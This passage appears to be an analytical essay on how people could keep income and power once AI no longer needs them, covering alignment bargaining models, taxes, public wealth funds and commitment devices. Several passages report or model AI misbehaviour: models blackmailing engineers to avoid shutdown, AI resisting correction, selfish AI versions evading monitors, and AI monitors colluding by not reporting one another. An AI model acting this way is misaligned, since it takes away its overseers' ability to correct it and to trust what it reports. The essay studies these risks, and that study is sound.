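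Whether people could safely accept such an AI therefore depends on what they could check and change. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would still dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. To contest a decision, people must be able to recognise that something is wrong with it, which is hard if they can't follow the reasoning. Rost considers a less demanding standard from the philosopher Joseph Raz, under which people can judge an authority by its track record. For example, a patient who knows nothing about surgery can still compare surgeons' survival rates, but can't rely on the comparison if the surgeons compile the figures and nobody else can check them.

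An AI's record of good behavior is also weaker evidence of goodwill if people could have punished it for behaving badly. Even an AI that cared nothing for people would have reason to behave well while they could shut it down, so decades of good service would not show what it would do once they no longer could. People would need some way to examine its motives directly and the power to change them if they found a fault, but with that power they would no longer be relying on the AI's goodwill alone.

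### Whose goodwill

Anyone who can correct an AI that cares about people can also make it stop caring. If one company could retrain the systems that fed a country, the country would depend on that company's goodwill. Requiring a court, a parliament and the developer to all approve any retraining would make abuse harder, but any one of them could then block an urgently needed correction.

Suppose a family lives on a monthly payment from automated factories. If the AI system running the factories decides for itself what to pay, the family relies on the system's goodwill. If the system does exactly what the factories' owner orders, the family relies on the owner. If the payment comes from a government that taxes the owner and that voters can't remove, the family relies on officials. In the last two cases, the family could go hungry even if the system were perfectly obedient. "Alignment" in the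 bargaining model from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* would then measure how much the people in control care about everyone else.

Human controllers, unlike AI systems, would need clean air and food themselves, and might have friends and relatives among the people who depended on them. But humans die, and a generous founder may leave the factories to heirs who feel no obligation to anyone. An AI system's disposition could last much longer, provided nobody retrained it.

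Some people might find it less degrading to depend on a machine than on a billionaire, and the philosopher Niko Kolodny offers a reason. As Pettit explains, Kolodny thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or being set beneath another person in a hierarchy, and that it can exist only between individual human beings. On this view, people who depended on a billionaire's obedient AI could be the billionaire's inferiors, but people who depended on an AI with a will of its own would not be its inferiors, even though they might be at its mercy. This is a reason to care who holds the power, but it doesn't show whether the AI or the billionaire would treat people better.

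### How much an AI would have to care

Mohseni's model gives a rough idea of how much care would be enough. The AI puts a weight of α, called its alignment, on human welfare and 1 − α on its own goal. Once it needs nothing from people and holds nearly all the bargaining power, it can divide resources almost however it likes. It gives people more only while the benefit to them, multiplied by α, is greater than the loss to its own goal, multiplied by 1 − α.

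Suppose again that AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that a fifth of them would leave people as well off as before AI. Once people have that fifth, each further unit raises their payoff by about 1.84. An AI with a capability of 10 could use the same unit to gain 10 towards its own goal. If α is 0.8, the AI compares 0.8 × 1.84, or about 1.5, with 0.2 × 10, or 2. It therefore gives people less than a fifth, which leaves them worse off than before AI. If α is 0.9, it compares about 1.7 with 1 and gives people more than a fifth. The two values are equal when α is c / (c + 1.84), where c is the AI's capability.

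| AI's capability | Weight on human welfare needed to keep people at their baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 |

More bargaining power would not help people much. However strong their bargaining position, α would still have to be at least 0.76 at a capability of 10 and 0.97 at a capability of 100.

The value of α depends on the units used for human welfare and the AI's goal in the model, so an α of 0.84 doesn't mean that an AI is 84% benevolent. Mohseni therefore relies only on the trend. In any units, the required weight approaches 1 as capability grows, provided that more resources always further the AI's goal.

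The AI must also care about people's real welfare, but training might teach it to care about something developers can measure, such as how satisfied people say they are. Suppose its α is 0.9, but extra resources raise the measure only half as much as they raise real welfare. The AI would then bargain as if its α were 0.82. At a capability of 10, that is slightly too low to keep people at their baseline, although 0.9 would have been enough.

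People with little leverage would need an AI's care long before it became fully independent of humanity. Mohseni calculates how much for an example in which 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Everyone else would need an α of 0.81 if the AI could keep half its productivity without human cooperation, and 0.96 if it could keep 90%.

### Goals that can be satisfied

The required weight approaches 1 only if the AI's goal is insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, what it gains from another unit of resources grows without limit compared with what people would gain. A system that wanted to compute as many digits of pi as possible could always use another power station, whereas one that wanted only a trillion digits could finish and then need no more power. Mohseni assumes insatiable goals to reach the strongest conclusion, and accepts that the assumption could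 be false.

Growth can offset a rise in the AI's capability. If capability rose from 10 to 100, but resources also became ten times as productive for people, the required weight would stay at 0.84, because each unit of resources would do ten times as much both for the AI's goal and for people.

Matthew Barnett argues that satisfying people takes few resources, so an AI with a limited goal would have little reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, as long as people care only about what they consume. In the model's simulations, the required weight depended heavily on the kind of goal. Among cases where the AI was highly independent, bargaining strongly favoured it and people had a lot to lose from conflict, the median required weight was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability. If that value didn't grow, the median was 0.51 and no case required a weight of 0.9 or more.

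Besides consumption, people may want the ability to correct the AI. Even a system with a limited goal has a reason to resist this, because correction might stop it from achieving that goal. Suppose people value control as much as consumption, and the AI would achieve its goal completely if nobody corrected it. If full control made correction certain, the AI would accept full control only if α were at least 0.67. If full control led to correction only 10% of the time, an α of 0.17 would be enough. Better oversight therefore requires an AI that cares more about people, although this requirement doesn't rise as the AI becomes more capable.

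Barnett's argument is strong for a system that handles one request at a time and then stops. It is weaker if the system's owner always wants more. A company, for example, could give such a system an endless series of limited tasks to increase its profit, and together these tasks might use as much land and energy as a single insatiable AI.

### Whether caring systems would survive competition

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so a version that doesn't care about people might replace one that does. Mohseni models this by assuming that versions spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose each version starts with 100 units. A caring version leaves 20 for people and keeps 80. A selfish version leaves nothing for people, but loses half its resources if monitors catch it. If they catch it 30% of the time, it keeps 85 on average and gradually displaces the caring version.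 Monitors would have to catch it 40% of the time to bring its average down to 80 and remove its advantage.

More generous systems are harder to protect. Suppose selfish systems lose half their resources when caught. If generous systems left people 40% of their resources, monitors would have to catch 80% of the selfish ones. If they left people 60%, even catching every selfish system would not be enough without a larger penalty.

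The danger increases if the monitors are AI systems and the selfish ones don't report each other, because detection then falls as selfish systems spread. Suppose monitors would catch 80% of offenders when nearly every system cared about people. In the 20% example, selfish systems would die out if they started as less than half of the population and take over if they started as more than half. Monitoring could therefore work well for years and then fail after a sudden influx of selfish systems. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

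One well-aligned system would also not be enough. Systems that all care somewhat about people may leave the giving to each other, because each is satisfied if another system helps people instead. If even one system with resources falls below the required α, it grows faster than those that give. Mohseni proves that people's share then eventually falls to or below the level that just restores their baseline. In a simulated transition to independent AI, people's average payoff fell below the baseline three quarters of the way through if the mix of systems stayed fixed, and less than a third of the way through if selection was fast.

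Competition need not favour selfish systems, because developers choose which versions to copy and customers may prefer a system that treats them well. In the model, a developer who retires a selfish version, or a customer who stops using it, imposes a sanction, so the same arithmetic applies. These sanctions work only if developers and customers can recognise a selfish system and want to be rid of it, but a company might want to keep one that left more for the company and less for the public.

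### Training models to care

Developers are already trying to train good values into their models. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly when tested on fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for ways to train this behaviour out of older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Training on situations like those in the test improved the models' scores on it, but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why.

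The advice result is encouraging because advising someone else is quite different from facing a threat of shutdown, so the model seems to have learned something more general than which answers the test rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues also put several versions of a small Claude model through further reinforcement learning, and the better-aligned versions stayed better aligned than the others throughout. This is some evidence that good behaviour can survive later training, though a single training run is short compared with the decades for which people might depend on an AI.

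Examples of good behaviour may not determine which values a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. Developers can use this to influence what a model learns, but someone who inspected only the examples could be wrong about the model's values.

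Both sets of experiments used models that still needed people to build and run their hardware. A population that relied on an AI's goodwill would need that goodwill to last in far more capable systems and in situations that nobody had trained or tested for.

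## Taxes, public ownership and binding commitments

People who own part of what AI systems produce, or have an enforceable claim to it, depend less on others' goodwill. A policy that gives them such a stake has to keep their income up as wages fall and leave them with power that others cannot take away. Several taxes and ownership schemes could keep incomes up. Preventing a later government, company or AI system from cancelling these measures is harder, and people have the best chance of doing so while they are still needed.

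### Basic income and basic capital

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. Universal basic capital gives everyone a share in companies or other capital, and so a share of the returns. With a basic income, the government might tax a factory's owner and send every citizen some of the money, whereas with basic capital every citizen would own part of the factory.

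Growiec and colleagues worked out how these policies would affect inequality as AI advances. As long as AI is a tool, or can do only some essential tasks, human work stays scarce and wages remain a substantial share of income. After full automation, the owners of chips and robots receive nearly all income. The table gives the long-run results, assuming the government pays out all tax revenue as a basic income.

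| Policy | AI as a tool, or partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Spreads ownership of capital and the income from it | Decides how people share nearly all income |
| Tax on capital or compute | Spreads income but not ownership | Spreads nearly all income but not ownership |
| Tax on consumption | Reduces inequality somewhat less | Reduces inequality somewhat less |
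| Tax on AI software | Helps at first, then fades | Helps at first, then fades |

A tax on AI software becomes less useful as software's share of income falls. It could be very useful at first, because very few people own AI software, and it would stay useful for longer under partial automation than if AI were only a tool. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs.

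A basic income can reduce relative inequality even without considering who pays for it. If one person has $10,000 and another has $90,000, giving each of them $20,000 cuts the ratio between their incomes from 9 to less than 4. Growiec and colleagues treat a basic income by itself as neutral because adding the same sum to every income leaves the absolute gaps unchanged.

How the payment grows matters more. Suppose output per head is $100,000 and everyone receives $20,000, or 20%. If output per head grows by 10% a year after inflation and politicians raise the payment only with inflation, then after ten years output per head will be about $259,000 in today's money and the payment will be less than 8% of it. The payment would still buy as much bread as before, but it would buy less land because land prices would have risen faster than inflation.

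Suppose a public fund owns 20% of all capital, and capital earns 95% of national income. The fund receives 19% of national income, and will still receive 19% after the economy has grown tenfold if it keeps its 20% share. If other owners reinvest half their returns, the fund must do the same to keep that share, which leaves 9.5% of national income for payouts. It can pay out the full 19% only if it gets new capital in some other way, such as a yearly transfer of shares.

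A basic income that rose automatically with capital income could match the fund. Growiec and colleagues favour both for this reason, but they expect basic capital to be more robust. Under a tax, owners keep their capital and can hide it, move it abroad, or lobby for basic income payments that grow more slowly than their profits.

Their framework measures inequality, not how much people have. If foreigners or AI systems took a larger share of a country's profits, inequality among its people could fall while they all became poorer. The economists also assume that no AI takes over, and they leave out elections and courts, so the results can be used to rank policies by how they would divide income but not by how long the policies would last.

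### Which taxes to use, and when

Governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed support. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on wages could raise. The maximum is about 46% of output if labour receives 60% of income and people adjust their hours moderately to their pay (an elasticity of 0.5), but just under 5% if labour receives 5% of income. American governments now collect taxes worth about 25% of output.

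Korinek and Lockwood would rely mostly on taxing consumption while people are still the main consumers. Suppose someone has $100 that will double in value if she invests it. With a 25% consumption tax, she can buy $80 worth of goods now or $160 worth later, so waiting still doubles what she gets. With a 25% tax on investment returns, she can buy $100 worth now or $175 worth later, so she has less reason to invest. The consumption tax also taxes existing wealth when its owners spend it. It usually falls hardest on the poor, who spend a larger share of their income, but equal payments to everyone can more than make up for that.

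Consumption taxes raise little revenue if AI systems or their owners put nearly everything into more data centres. If people's purchases were only 10% of output, a 25% tax on them would raise 2.5% of output. For this case, Korinek and Lockwood model an AI that owns all capital, and ask what share of that capital the government should take each year for people to live on. In the simplest version, the best rate is about 4%, which reflects how much people prefer income now to income later. At that rate, capital that would otherwise grow by 20% a year would grow by about 15%, and so would people's income. Under other standard assumptions, the best rate is about 11%.

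The calculation assumes that the government can make the AI pay. An AI that owned all capital might also run the tax office and the police, in which case it would pay the 4% only if it chose to.

Growiec and colleagues are more willing to tax capital early, but their framework leaves out how a tax changes investment. Korinek and Lockwood's advice is better for an economy that still needs investors. It would also suit AI companies, because it spares the chips they use in production from tax. *Public finance in the age of AI*, the Brookings edition of Korinek and Lockwood's paper, discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

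The two teams also mean different things by a token tax. AI models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies often charge by the token. Growiec and colleagues treat a token tax as a tax on software income, which they expect to fade. Korinek and Lockwood treat it as a consumption tax if only final customers pay it. The price of tokens also covers chips and electricity, so the revenue might last longer than Growiec and colleagues expect.

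*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes how a token tax might work. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed a customer. The firms that rent out computing power would check the token counts, since AI companies could underreport them. Where nobody could verify a count, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, as Norway has done with oil. Reliable outside checks do not exist yet, and if a company ran a free model on its own computers, there would be no seller to tax.

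Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced all its clerks with AI would pay nothing, even though this kind of use erodes wages. A general sales tax would at least raise some revenue when customers bought the insurance.

### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil wealth since 1982. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Politicians may invest the fund's principal but not spend it. The constitution does not protect the dividend, which an ordinary law set by a formula based on the fund's earnings over five years.

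In 2016, after oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting each resident's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. Three current and former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the dividend every year and the governor may veto it, regardless of the formula. Since 2018 the law has limited withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value, and legislators decide each year how much of that goes to residents. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, although prices had more than tripled since then.

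Norway's fund pays no individual dividends. The government deposits its oil income in the fund, which invests it abroad. Since 2001, a guideline has limited spending to the fund's expected real return, which politicians put at 4% a year until 2017 and 3% since then. The fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, so 3% is about $9,000 each, which Norwegians receive mainly as public services. A simple majority in parliament could abandon the guideline. Parliament spent more than 3% during the pandemic, but it has mostly kept to the rule.

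Norway's guideline has therefore lasted better than Alaska's law, even though it has less legal force. One likely reason is that Norway also collects high taxes on wages and spending, whereas Alaska has no state income tax, so its dividend competes with schools and roads for the same money. After full automation, every government might be in Alaska's position, with capital income as its only large source of revenue. Alaska's experience also shows the value of constitutional protection. Politicians have repeatedly cut the dividend, which is set by ordinary law, but have left alone the principal, which the constitution protects.

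Owning shares does not guarantee much influence over a company. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the rules under which its sovereign wealth fund sells shares for ethical reasons, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its holdings in large technology firms. A population that lived on AI profits could be just as reluctant to restrain AI companies.

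### Proposals and laws in 2025 and 2026

The most far-reaching American proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, from June 2026, which would require the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a public fund. The bill would also create a seven-member commission to oversee the fund and give the government votes and board seats at the companies, according to a Congressional Research Service report described in Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay a 5% annual dividend, or about $1,000 per person. Paying $20,000 per person at the same rate would require a fund 20 times as large.

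The bill would give the public more power than most proposals would, because the public would have votes inside the companies. But the commission would cast those votes, so whoever chose the commission's members would control the votes. Congress could also repeal the act by an ordinary majority.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen, higher capital gains taxes on top earners and, as The Decoder reports, corporate taxes on AI earnings. It calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed sum of money. To keep pace with the economy, people's access would have to be a fixed share of all compute, because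 a fixed number of chips would lose value as better ones appeared.

Anthropic's (2026) economic framework, published in June, ties its measures to unemployment. At around 5% unemployment, it proposes investment accounts for every child at birth and insurance against lower wages. At around 10%, it proposes larger unemployment benefits. The company would turn to basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes only if unemployment passed its historic highs, and it is less certain about the right policies for that case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

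Very little of this is law. By December 2026, Congress had not passed the Sanders bill, and President Trump had discussed government stakes in AI companies without announcing a plan. The government has owned about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel since August 2025, but citizens receive no direct payments from that stake. No country has a permanent universal basic income, according to Growiec and colleagues.

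The Trump Account, part of the tax law of July 2025, is the closest thing to basic capital that Congress has enacted. The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money is invested in an index fund of American companies. At a 7% return, the deposit would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18 and could then pay around $135 a year. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, so children from richer families will tend to have much larger accounts. Account holders can withdraw the money in adulthood, so some will spend all of it.

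### Obstacles

Owners can move capital to a country that taxes it less. Governments could respond by agreeing on a minimum tax, by taxing land, which nobody can move, or by taxing sales to their own residents. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to set each company's contribution to a basic capital fund by its domestic sales, so that a company couldn't reduce its contribution by moving its headquarters. Agreements on minimum rates are harder to keep. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the scheme.

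Most countries have no leading AI company to tax or own. A token tax would help them because each government would collect it from customers living in its own country. Argentina, for example, could tax Argentines' use of an American model. Irwin and colleagues concede that the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. But they argue that a group of countries would be harder to intimidate than one, and point out that the European Union passed its AI Act despite American opposition.

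Countries without AI companies could also buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway does. Poor countries can't afford many, and the government of the country where the assets are held can block access to them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. That was a response to a war, but it shows that a country living on income from foreign shares would depend on foreign governments.

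Owners will oppose giving up half their shares, and they might sue, because the constitution restricts the taking of private property. But *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that most Americans support such a transfer. Some owners may also want the government to take a smaller stake. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking protection from regulation and Chinese competition. A public stake could make the public richer, but it could also make a company harder to restrain, because the government would have a reason to protect its profits.

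Investors who expect a government to take half of a company will invest only if the company promises about twice the return. A one-time, unannounced transfer would not reduce later investment if investors believed the government would never repeat it. But they would have good reason to doubt this, which is partly why Korinek and Lockwood consider such a tax on existing wealth impractical. Buying the shares at the market price would avoid the problem, but half the shares of the largest AI companies would cost more than the federal government collects in a year.

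A slower transfer might be a reasonable compromise. If each company gave a public fund new shares equal to 1% of its existing shares every year, the fund would own about 18% after 20 years. Other investors' stakes would shrink by about 1% a year, which they could plan for, and the government would pay nothing.

### Acting while people still have leverage

The slow transfer would take 20 years, and people might lose their leverage before it finished. If companies stopped needing workers after five years and could then block the scheme, the fund would never own more than about 5%. A law that transferred 18% at the start would give people the whole stake while they could still strike, vote and refuse permission for data centres.

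The most important part of Anthropic's framework has this problem. Mass unemployment would trigger the largest transfers, but employers would then need far fewer people. Voters might still be able to pass the necessary taxes, since the unemployed would be numerous and angry. But Axios reports that the AI leaders who propose such measures know how dangerous the politics of extreme wealth could become. A motive based on that danger lasts only as long as the danger does, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of voting rights. Anthropic does propose its investment accounts early, and its *Economic Research* lists "Building worker stakes in AI-driven growth before disruption arrives" among its research fund's priorities.

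Governments that act early might commit to the wrong policy, because nobody knows how far AI will go. Korinek and Lockwood point out that public ownership of shares reduces this risk, because the income from them adjusts automatically. If AI progress stalled, a public fund would earn modest returns and people would still have wages. If AI replaced most workers, the fund's income would rise as wages fell. Committing early to a fixed basic income for everyone would be riskier, since the government would owe the same amount whether or not AI had made the country rich.

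### Who could undo a commitment

An early law helps only if it is still in force when people have lost their leverage.

| Commitment | Who could undo it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary law | A majority of legislators |
| Constitutional right | A supermajority, or judges who reinterpret it |
| Shares that people cannot sell | Legislators, or companies that dilute the shares or shift profits elsewhere |
| Jointly controlled chips | Enough of the people who hold the keys, or anyone who can make chips without locks |
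| International agreement | Any government willing to bear the cost of leaving |

A constitutional right to a share of capital income would have prevented Governor Walker's veto. A right to 10% of capital income would leave judges less discretion than a right to "an adequate income", which they would have to define. Either right would work only if officials obeyed the courts. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes budgets that only a supermajority could change, but warns that legal safeguards stop working once people no longer have the skill to use them. In Sahoo's simulations, formal rights to contest decisions and similar measures delay that point from 15–20 years to 25–35. Those dates come from the model's assumptions, not from data, but the warning is reasonable because citizens can't challenge a budget that neither they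 nor anyone they trust can understand.

Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate their basic capital, because otherwise ownership would soon become concentrated again. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers became very rich. A ban on sales would prevent this, though it would also stop someone from selling shares to pay for an operation. It would not stop a company from diluting the public's stake by issuing new shares. If the public owned 20 of a company's 100 shares and the company sold 100 new ones to its founders at a low price, the public's stake would fall to 10%. To prevent this, the law would have to give the public new shares whenever the company issued any.

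Control of chips could protect people even if owners ignored the law. Suppose the chips in every large data centre stopped working each month unless three of five keyholders approved. The keyholders might be the legislature, the highest court, a regulator, the company and an assembly of citizens chosen by lot. If the company stopped paying the public's dividend, any three of them could shut down its chips by withholding approval. Engineers would first have to build locks that AI systems and their owners could not remove, and Irwin and colleagues list secure ways of tracking chips as a problem for researchers to solve. The locks would also be useless against an AI that could make its own chips.

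The people who hold the keys decide who benefits. If all five keyholders were American, a farmer in Kenya would gain nothing from them, and if one president appointed all five, most Americans would gain nothing either. Controlling chips can also raise money. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan in which countries cap the total number of robots and chips, sell permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. The same institution would then provide people's income and limit AI's growth, so one decision to lift the cap could end both.

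International agreements can protect people from their own government. If ten countries promised each other to pay a fixed share of AI profits to their citizens, a government that stopped paying might lose access to the others' markets or chips. This works only while the others gain by enforcing the promise. American companies' exemption from the global minimum tax suggests that the others may not enforce it against the strongest member.

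Combining these devices would help because a different group of people would have to agree to undo each one. A dividend protected by a constitutional right, unsellable shares and jointly held keys would survive a hostile legislature as long as the courts and most of the keyholders upheld it. The protection would be much weaker if copies of one AI system advised the legislators, drafted the court's rulings and managed the keys.
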